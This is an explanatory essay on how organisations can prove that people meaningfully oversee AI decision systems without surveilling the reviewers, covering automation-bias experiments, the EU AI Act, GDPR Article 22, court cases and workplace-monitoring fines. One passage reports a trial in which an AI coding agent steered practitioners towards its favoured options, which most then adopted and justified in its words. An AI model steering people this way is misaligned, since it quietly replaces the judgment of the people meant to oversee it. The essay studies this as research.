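# Verifying human oversight of AI without building a surveillance system

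## What it takes to show that people oversee an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system in use and have the ability and authority to correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers rely on it as a safeguard where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, and they increasingly expect organisations to show that it happens. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In Colorado, as Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, employers who want to argue that an AI score did not shape a hiring decision will soon need evidence about the person who decided, such as what else that person consulted, how much time they had, and whether they were free to go against the score. Such evidence is awkward to collect because much of a review happens in the reviewer's head, and the most direct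 way to learn about it is to watch the reviewer at work.

A hypothetical agency decides applications for public benefits. An AI system recommends a decision on each of the 60,000 applications it receives a year. Forty caseworkers, in five teams of eight, review every recommendation before it takes effect, or 1,500 each per year. The system gets 5% of its recommendations wrong (3,000 a year), and the caseworkers override 3% of all recommendations (1,800 a year). The agency can count the overrides in its own records, but it would have to work through cases again to learn how many recommendations were wrong.

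Now an auditor asks for proof that the caseworkers really review. An auditor here is anyone outside the reviewing team who judges the evidence, such as a regulator, a court or an independent assessor. The easiest proof to produce is telemetry, the data that software records automatically about how people use it. The agency's case software could log every click and every screen, and a camera on the monitor could add eye movements. Within a month the agency would have a minute-by-minute file on 40 people, but it would still have to guess whether any of them had thought about a case.

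### What counts as oversight

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective if harms become rarer and less severe, so a caseworker who studies every file carefully but never catches a mistake is not overseeing the system effectively.

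Oversight usually takes one of three forms. People may approve each output before it takes effect, as the caseworkers do, watch a running system and step in when something looks wrong, or review its overall performance from time to time. Practitioners call these being in the loop, on the loop and over the loop. Approving each output gives the tightest control but is the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people with heavy caseloads end up rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without forming their own judgment.

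Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. At the agency, a caseworker corrects the recommendation for one applicant, an analyst notices that the system has begun to turn down far more applicants from one district, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. Approval of each output raises the most serious privacy problem because the records it leaves are mostly about the caseworker, whereas records of the analyst's work are mostly about the AI system.

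### Why a person at the desk is weak evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had set the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. Although a qualified person made every reading, many readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures do not apply directly to an ordinary clinic, where errors may be much rarer and the tool is real.

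Automation bias is one of several problems with human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions that organisations make about human oversight, with a case for each. Several involve the idea that a decision is a human one if a person has the final say. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the score. The EDPS advises deployers (organisations that use a system under their own authority) to treat a tool that people rely on this heavily as if it ran by itself.

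Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but lack the ability or the motive to use it. Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare claims and sent out debt notices, staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to stop a bad notice, but performance targets rewarded volume. Many employees processed notices without proper review, yet a log of who had handled each notice would have looked much like a record of oversight.

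Agreement rates are ambiguous too. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could be because the advice was good and the officers sensibly accepted it, or because they had stopped checking it. The same ambiguity applies to the caseworkers at the invented agency, who agree with their system 97% of the time.

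### Four claims that the evidence might support

The auditor's request, to show that people really review, runs together four claims:

1. The agency assigned a competent person.
2. That person could intervene.
3. That person formed a judgment.
4. Review actually catches errors.

They are worth separating because evidence for one often does not support the next, and because some require much closer monitoring of the reviewers than others.

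Assignment is the easiest to show. Rosters, job descriptions and training records are enough, though they reveal little about how anyone behaves at work. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) sketch the sort of checklist an auditor could use: the reviewer has had adequate training, the reviewer has been told about automation bias, and there is a stop button. They worry that an organisation can tick every box while its oversight remains ineffective. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the skills needed to oversee them, so a certificate from three years ago may no longer reflect the reviewer's competence.

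The best guide to the power to intervene is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that an effective reviewer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. People lack causal power if they can only observe, or if they have only what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. Knowledge depends partly on what reaches the reviewer. As *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out about public services, a competent reviewer cannot correct an output that the system never routes to a human. An auditor can check most of this by examining the workplace to find out whether an override changes the decision, who may make one, whether a manager has to sign it, and how many cases a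 caseworker must close in a day. These facts reveal a lot about the agency and almost nothing about any individual caseworker, so an auditor can check this claim with little intrusion on privacy.

The temptation to monitor people begins with trying to verify that they exercised judgment. Telemetry has some use here, mostly for showing that no judgment took place, as when a caseworker approves a 40-page application in two seconds without opening it. But a caseworker who has the file on screen for ten minutes may be thinking carefully, talking on the phone or daydreaming, and eye tracking helps only a little in telling which.

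Asking reviewers for written reasons seems a better idea, but those reasons can look the same whether a reviewer was convinced by a good argument or merely copied it. In a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without telling the participants. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Neither option was a mistake, and some participants may have been persuaded by the agent's arguments.

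Even if the agency could prove that every caseworker forms an independent view, that would not show that they catch errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The system was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, then 0%. Half the physicians had to commit to their own answer before they saw the system's. The accuracy of these unaided answers held steady throughout, but that of the final answers did not. In the last block, the physicians who had committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer straight away. Only 12.5% of all participants said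 afterwards, without prompting, that the system had got worse.

Because there were two possible answers and the system was always wrong, those last scores are also detection rates, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch. They warrant caution because the sample is small. The researchers also mismatched sound and picture in the last block, so the cause of the drop there is uncertain. Still, after the researchers had recorded the physicians' own judgments, many physicians abandoned theirs for a wrong answer.

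A detection rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. Suppose 800 of the agency's 1,800 overrides fall on wrong recommendations and 1,000 on correct ones, and each override flips the outcome. The detection rate is 800 out of 3,000, or 27%, and the false-alarm rate is 1,000 out of 57,000, or under 2%. Even with that low false-alarm rate, the agency ends the year with 3,200 wrong decisions, 200 more than if the caseworkers had approved everything. A log of clicks would not show this. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for correction rates, reasons and review times together with a qualitative look at actual cases, because reviewers can correct often without correcting well.

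Little is known about how often real reviewers fail in this way. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and work on how people oversee AI in their ordinary jobs has only begun.

### When measurement becomes surveillance

An agency that counts the cases each team reviews is measuring its work, and few people would object. Measurement gradually turns into surveillance of the reviewers as it takes on any of four features. It is identifiable when a result attaches to a named or easily recognised person. It is continuous when it runs all the time instead of on set occasions. It is hidden when reviewers do not know what the employer collects, or when. It is open to reuse when the employer may draw on the data for pay, promotion or discipline. A caseworker's signature on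 a decision is identifiable, but it is a single act and the caseworker knows about it. It starts to look more like surveillance once a manager ranks staff by the decisions they signed. The plan to log clicks and eye movements could easily have all four features.

Reuse is the easiest risk to overlook because it can happen months after the data is collected. The agency may gather telemetry for the auditor in good faith, but if it keeps the file, someone may later want to use it to identify slow caseworkers.

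Monitoring caseworkers may raise legal questions, and it can also distort their reviews. The EDPS holds that reviewers can exercise real agency only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. It also recommends regular external audits of how uncritically reviewers depend on the system. Both points are sound, but they are in tension, because caseworkers might reasonably fear a file that shows how often each of them, by name, disagrees with the system. A prudent caseworker would drift towards whatever override rate looks normal. The tension is partly eased because the auditor wants to know whether the agency's review works, and only rarely whether a particular caseworker's does.

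### What the auditor, the employer and the reviewers have to hide

The auditor depends on records produced by the employer, but has good reason to distrust them. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that in hindsight an organisation can defend whatever it did as the best possible option. The auditor must also keep secret which cases it will inspect, because an employer that knew in advance could tidy up those files and leave the rest.

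The agency, as the employer, may want to hide that caseloads are too high for real review or that managers disapprove of overrides. It may also suspect its own staff of rubber-stamping. When something goes wrong, it has an interest in being able to say that a human approved the decision. Gaube and colleagues describe reviewers who become scapegoats in this way, blamed for failures that began with designers or organisations.

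Reviewers may have shortcuts to conceal. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) relays a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading. A caseworker who uses a chatbot to get through too many files has good reason to hide both the chatbot and the caseload, although the auditor should hear about the caseload. A log of clicks and eye movements would expose the chatbot, but the auditor would have to rely on the agency to explain the caseload.

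## Establishing what the law requires as evidence

An auditor can insist only on the proof that the law requires, and the law is much clearer about some of the four claims than about others. It usually requires an organisation to assign a competent person who has the power to intervene. Some rules also depend on whether that person formed a judgment. The law is vaguest about whether review catches errors, although catching errors is the reason for having review.

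The AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight, but they do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Others are built into products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for systems in products.

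The invented agency's system is stand-alone, and the agency may have even longer to comply. If a system is already in use when the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer with an old, unchanged hiring tool has no such deadline, so an auditor may first need to find out when the system went into service and what has changed since.

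### What the AI Act asks for

Four articles matter most here. The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 alone and made small changes to Article 27.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The relevant events are those that help identify risks or help the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) and the deployer monitor how it runs. These are mostly facts about the system. The article does not mention review times, overrides or, for most systems, reviewers' names, so a log could satisfy Article 12 without settling any of the four claims.

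The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 generally forbids deployers from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, and an auditor can hardly check that without their names. Article 12 does not require a benefits agency to log which caseworker handled which file, though the agency may have other reasons to do so.

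Article 14 is a design rule that applies mainly to the provider. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

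Most of this concerns the power to intervene. An auditor can check that power by reading the provider's technical documentation, which has to demonstrate compliance, and by trying to override an output in the interface. Article 14 is weaker than it looks on judgment, because it requires the provider to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen could arguably be enough, and the experiments with radiologists and physicians described earlier suggest that an auditor could infer little from it about reviewers' judgment.

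The word "effectively" is harder to interpret. Article 14 also says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If that word and that aim have legal force, a system whose reviewers miss nearly every error does not comply, even if all its controls work. But the article sets no minimum detection rate and specifies no test, so a provider could argue that it only has to make effective oversight possible.

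The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is the Act's clearest demand for evidence that the organisation assigned a suitable person, though the article does not prescribe a form of proof. "Authority" and "support" also relate to that person's power to intervene, and support could reasonably include a manageable caseload. The agency could offer job descriptions, training records, its rules on who may override the system, and the number of cases each team has to close.

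Training certificates alone may not be enough. Article 4, which already applies, sets a separate duty on AI literacy among staff in general. The Omnibus softened that duty, so organisations must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 makes no such allowance for the people who oversee a high-risk system. A general course on AI may help an agency comply with Article 4 but still leave a caseworker without the competence to review benefit decisions.

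Deployers must also keep the logs that the AI system generates automatically, as far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. If the agency kept them for only six months, it would hold records of about 30,000 recommendations at any time, and the log for an applicant who complained in the eighth month would be gone. An auditor who wants to examine a whole year has to ask for longer retention in advance. A record of caseworkers' clicks in the agency's own case software is not a log generated by the AI system, so the agency cannot justify keeping one just by citing Article 26. The Act also does not require anyone to watch reviewers' faces for signs of attention, and it bans most AI that infers emotions at work.

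One duty in Article 26 is closer to a requirement to catch errors. Deployers must monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. A record that the agency noticed a run of bad refusals, told the provider and stopped using the system would be good evidence that someone was paying attention to the system as a whole, but it might show very little about how carefully caseworkers review individual files.

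Article 27 requires an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights before deployment. It applies to public bodies and to private firms that provide public services, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. It also applies to deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The agency would have to carry one out. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight, along with its internal governance and complaint procedures.

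Such a document can show whom the agency planned to assign and what powers it meant to give them. It cannot show that anyone formed a judgment or caught an error, because nobody has reviewed anything yet. An auditor can use it mainly to compare what the agency planned with what it does. If the assessment allows twenty minutes for each application and caseworkers have only six, the agency needs to explain the difference.

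The Omnibus lets deployers refer to or reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, a similar assessment that data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data. This saves work, but a passage written about applicants' privacy may be of little use in judging whether caseworkers can resist a bad recommendation. National law may also require more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies, which member states may exceed.

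### Duties that may arrive before the standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into things people can check. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The main candidate for oversight is prEN 18229-1, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, described the draft as still under development in December 2025. The International Organization for Standardization also has a project on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which Langer and colleagues listed as a committee draft, an early stage, in 2025.

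In July 2026 the European Union still cited the late arrival of standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed starting the rules only once it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament rejected that plan and chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standard on oversight does not exist by then.

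A finished standard would help the provider more than the agency, since the success of review depends in large part on staffing and management. For deployers, the Commission's guidelines, which must now cover Article 26, may matter more. Meanwhile, AESIA's guide offers non-binding advice, and one of its two running examples is a system that grants public aid. It includes a self-assessment questionnaire and a measure headed "forced error", so it at least touches on both asking organisations about their oversight and testing it.

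### When a human decision is really an automated one

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies to the agency. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

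Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". The article does not apply if a caseworker actually makes the decision, even if an AI recommendation influenced it, but it does apply if the caseworker only clicks "approve", and the agency then needs one of the exceptions. DLA Piper notes that the joint board of European data protection authorities has consistently held that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Without that requirement, an employer or agency could easily avoid the article by having someone click "approve".

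This makes the GDPR stricter than the AI Act about judgment but more lenient about errors. A caseworker who reads the whole file, thinks hard and wrongly agrees with the system has still made a human decision. Proof that the caseworkers catch 27% of wrong recommendations, as in the earlier example, or even 90%, would not settle whether Article 22 applies.

The two laws also differ in that an AI Act auditor can look at the agency's arrangements as a whole, while an applicant who invokes Article 22 wants to know about one decision. Suppose caseworkers seriously consider 59,000 applications a year and accept the AI's output on the other 1,000 without doing so. The overall record looks good, but those 1,000 applicants may each have received a solely automated decision. To answer one of them, the agency needs some record of that case. This is the strongest legal reason for keeping evidence about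 individual reviews, though it does not mean the evidence has to be a recording of the caseworker at work.

Responsibility can also extend beyond the person who signs the decision to the company that supplied the score. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank or other third party draws strongly on it. If an outside company scores the agency's applicants and the caseworkers nearly always follow the score, both organisations may have to consider Article 22. Hennis (2026) rightly stresses in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that a deployer cannot transfer its duty to a supplier by contract, because the supplier's compliance documents are evidence about the tool and do not show that anyone at the deployer considered the output.

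### Uber and Ola in court

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had shut some of the drivers out of its app over alleged fraud, and they wanted to know how it had reached those decisions. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that a specialist team then investigated. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021.

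The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the human part of the process was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court therefore treated the decisions as automated, and Uber owed the drivers information about how it had made them.

Uber had a team and could describe a procedure, which is some evidence that it had assigned people to the task. But it could not show that these people were competent or that they had weighed the drivers' cases. It could have provided much of the missing evidence with little monitoring, by describing the employees' training, showing what material they had, and explaining how they assessed the driver's account.

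In Ola's case, software assigned drivers a fraud-probability score and an earnings profile at earlier steps, and the court treated both as automated decision-making that Ola had to explain. A company whose process ends with a human review may therefore still be making automated decisions earlier on. If the agency's system sorted applicants into "urgent" and "can wait" before any caseworker saw a file, and the wait cost people money, it would be risky to assume that the final human review covered the sorting.

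Three years later the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated suspensions and removals of drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Hennis reports that the violations have stopped and that Uber says people now take part in such decisions. Uber is appealing. Only one GDPR fine, against Meta, has been larger, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

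The fine should worry companies with no reviewers. The 2023 ruling is a more useful precedent for an organisation like the agency, because the company in that case had reviewers but could not demonstrate their contribution. Platform companies will also have to follow the EU's Platform Work Directive, which has its own rules on human review.

Producing overrides for show would be the wrong response to these cases. Hennis proposes that a reviewer should be able to depart from the system's proposal, and should do so often enough to prove that the option is real. The first requirement is sound, but the second could encourage caseworkers to reject good recommendations, and a very accurate system may give even a careful reviewer few reasons to disagree. An agency can show that overriding works by pointing to a few well-documented cases in which an override changed the result, without setting a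 quota.

### The British and Californian tests

The UK inherited the GDPR and has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The government can also specify by regulation whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular situations.

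This looks similar to the European test, but the consequences of failing it are different. Under EU law the organisation needs a specific exception, whereas in the UK it may usually make significant automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as the health data in many benefit claims. A British organisation whose reviewers add little therefore has more reason to admit it and offer a proper appeal. That could be better for everyone than pretending to review decisions, although it shifts the burden of noticing and challenging bad decisions onto the people affected.

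California comes nearest to a list of things to prove. The state's privacy agency has issued regulations on automated decision-making technology, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid that label, a business needs a person who:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
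- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

These requirements match the claims about competence, judgment and the power to intervene quite well, but again leave out the fourth, error-catching. Judgment remains the hardest to prove. A business that fails the test must give notice before it uses the technology, offer people a way to opt out (with exceptions), and explain the technology's role on request. The regulations cover larger businesses and decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, so they would not apply to a public benefits agency in California.

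Since October 2025, California's separate civil rights rules for employers have covered automated systems that help a person decide, so employers cannot avoid the rules by arguing about how much the person contributed. This gives them less reason to exaggerate the person's role or to monitor staff to prove it. The rules also require employers to keep relevant records for four years, whereas the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months.

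### Checklists or tests

Of these rules, only the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight seems to cover whether reviewers catch errors, and it does not explain how to demonstrate that they do. Langer and colleagues compare a checklist like the one described earlier with an empirical test, in which researchers have reviewers oversee a system for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should, and override correctly. A test can also compare ways of organising oversight, for instance by showing reviewers different kinds of explanation.

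Checklists are cheap, familiar to auditors and intrude little on reviewers' privacy, since most of the answers concern the organisation. But it is hard to know when a checklist is complete. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding requirements indefinitely, such as reviewers' skills or the maximum time anyone should spend on oversight. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the checklist.

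Tests give direct evidence of whether people catch errors, but they require staff who can design studies and interpret the results. A result may not apply in another setting, and it can go out of date when the provider updates the system or the staff change. Some outputs also have no agreed right answer. For example, whether a caseworker should have overridden a recommendation as unfair depends on which definition of fairness is used, and no decision can satisfy them all.

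The problem of context is less serious for a single deployer than for a standards body, which needs findings that hold across hospitals, banks and benefit offices. The agency needs to know only whether its own 40 caseworkers catch errors in its own kind of case, and a modest test on realistic applications could give it a fair idea. Testing is harder for small firms. Langer and colleagues worry that legal uncertainty most burdens businesses without a compliance department. A firm with two reviewers could not easily afford a good study, and could not keep the identity of a reviewer who did badly hidden.

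They suggest combining the methods, for instance by using a test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but an agency that rubber-stamps decisions can still tick every box, so its answers wouldn't prompt a test. It would be safer to base the decision to test on how much harm a missed error could do, and to add some tests at random.

A checklist can also include measures of results. The European Data Protection Supervisor has published one for EU institutions. According to DLA Piper, it covers training, logs, appeals and the authority to override, as well as measures such as error-detection rates and the findings of sample reviews. An agency that had a certificate for every caseworker but didn't know how many errors they catch would be unable to report an error-detection rate.

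## Establishing what may be collected about reviewers

Evidence about how caseworkers review is also personal data about the caseworkers. The GDPR may require the agency to prove that a person made a decision, but it also limits how the agency can gather that proof. Human rights law and labour law add more limits, and in some countries staff representatives can delay or block a monitoring tool. No official list of permitted data exists, so the agency has to justify each kind of data separately and state its purpose.

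### The tests in the GDPR

An employer needs one of six legal bases before it can use personal data about its staff. Consent is one of them, but it is valid only if people can refuse or withdraw it without negative consequences, and a caseworker who depends on the agency for a salary can rarely be sure of that. European data protection authorities accept employees' consent only in exceptional cases. Relying on consent would also produce poor evidence, because caseworkers who rubber-stamp decisions would have the most reason to opt out.

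Scale AI, a US company, runs Outlier, a platform that pays freelancers to write prompts and rank answers for AI training. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against the company in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the company collects huge amounts of data about these workers, tracks them invasively and makes them pass biometric identity checks to earn money. noyb also alleges in the complaints that the company left workers' requests for their own data unanswered, as Rijo reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo wrote. Scale AI calls the allegations unfounded and says it discloses its practices and contributors consent to them.

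The company's own notice complicates that defence. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examined the notice, which covers a tool that captures workers' screens roughly once a minute on some projects. In it, the company expressly does not rely on consent under the GDPR. Workers may refuse the tool, but they then cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it, so their consent would be hard to call free.

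The notice relies instead on legitimate interests, the usual basis for private employers. An employer that uses it must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the workers' interests and rights do not outweigh it. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so the agency would have to point to a legal obligation or a public task laid down in EU or national law and explain why that duty requires the data. The agency clearly needs a record of each decision to carry out its duty to decide benefit claims, but its need for a record of each keystroke is much less obvious.

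Whatever the basis, the data must be necessary, meaning the agency could not reasonably achieve its aim as well by less intrusive means. Suppose it wants to know whether caseworkers open an application before approving it. It could log every page they view and for how long, but recording a yes or no for each case would be enough. The UK's data protection regulator used similar reasoning in February 2024 when it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because ID cards or fobs would have worked.

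Proportionality is a separate test. Even if eye tracking were the least intrusive way to find out whether caseworkers read a page, the agency would still have to weigh the value of knowing against the intrusion of watching 40 people's eyes all day. A measurement that reveals little about judgment can justify only a little intrusion.

The agency must also decide on its purpose in advance and tell staff. If it gathers data to show an auditor how review works, it can't assume that it may also use the data to rank caseworkers. A new use must be compatible with the original one, which depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and how the new use might affect them. Using audit data to discipline someone would usually be hard to defend on both counts.

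The GDPR sets no general retention period and requires only that the agency delete data once it no longer needs them, so it can keep some records much longer than others. The agency may need the reasons for a refusal for as long as the applicant can appeal, but it could delete the time a caseworker opened the file once it has calculated a team average. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the data still fall under the GDPR as long as someone can link them back to a person.

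Systematic monitoring of staff will usually also require a data protection impact assessment. The assessment an agency wrote for its AI system may deal almost entirely with applicants, so the agency would need to extend it to cover caseworkers or write another. The assessment has to describe and justify the monitoring, identify the risks to staff and set out safeguards. Where appropriate, the agency must also ask staff or their representatives for their views. If a high risk remains, the agency must consult the data protection authority before the monitoring starts.

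### Bărbulescu and the limits of workplace rules

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, including at work. It is separate from EU law and also binds non-EU countries such as the UK. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, the leading case on workplace monitoring, an employer had asked a sales engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. It banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for nine days, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included exchanges with his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

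In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by eleven votes to six that those courts had failed to protect his rights. It listed the questions that a national court should ask:

- Did the employer clearly tell the employee in advance that it might monitor communications, and how?
- How much did it monitor, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
- Did it have a legitimate reason, and a particularly strong one if it read the content of messages?
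- Could it have used a less intrusive method?
- What were the consequences for the employee, and did the employer use the results for its stated aim?
- What safeguards did the employee have?

The Romanian courts had not established whether Bărbulescu's employer warned him before the monitoring began, or whether it could have achieved its aim without reading his messages. The ban on personal use did not decide the case, because an employer's rules cannot eliminate private life at work.

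The Court allows some monitoring, including some secret monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019) it accepted hidden cameras above supermarket tills, which had run for ten days after the manager noticed large losses. The manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft, and the tills were already in view of customers. An agency preparing for an audit has no such suspicion about any caseworker and can tell them all what it collects, so it would struggle to justify secret monitoring.

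As a public body, the agency also needs a basis in national law for any interference with its staff's private life. The Court found against Montenegro in 2017 because a public university had installed cameras in lecture halls without meeting the conditions in national law.

### Amazon's scanners

Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's warehouses in France, gave workers handheld scanners that recorded their tasks. The data let the company time each worker's activity and breaks, as Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024) describes. According to Willkie's *CNIL fines Amazon € 32 million for illegally monitoring employees* (2024), press reports and employees' complaints prompted the French regulator, CNIL, to investigate in 2019. CNIL announced a €32 million fine in January 2024.

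The CNIL condemned three indicators Amazon used to monitor workers. One flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last. Another recorded scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and a third recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The regulator objected that workers might have to justify even short breaks. It also considered it excessive to keep all the data and resulting statistics for every employee, as Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reported. Amazon had kept them for 31 days. The CNIL thought supervisors could use real-time data and a selection of aggregated figures, such as weekly ones, to help a struggling worker.

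Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court overturned key findings and held that some tools for tracking productivity in real time were lawful. Older summaries that cite only the €32 million decision therefore make the law look stricter than it is.

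The case matters to the agency because an alert for approving an application within two seconds would closely resemble Amazon's alert for scanning too fast, as both treat speed as a sign of careless work. After the appeal, an employer has a better argument that such an alert can be lawful, but Amazon still had to pay €15 million, so the ruling did not give employers general permission to time people. An agency that kept individual timings briefly and then relied on group figures would be in a reasonable position even under the CNIL's stricter view.

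### Attention, emotion and fatigue

Eye tracking could also violate the AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture or the way someone types. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

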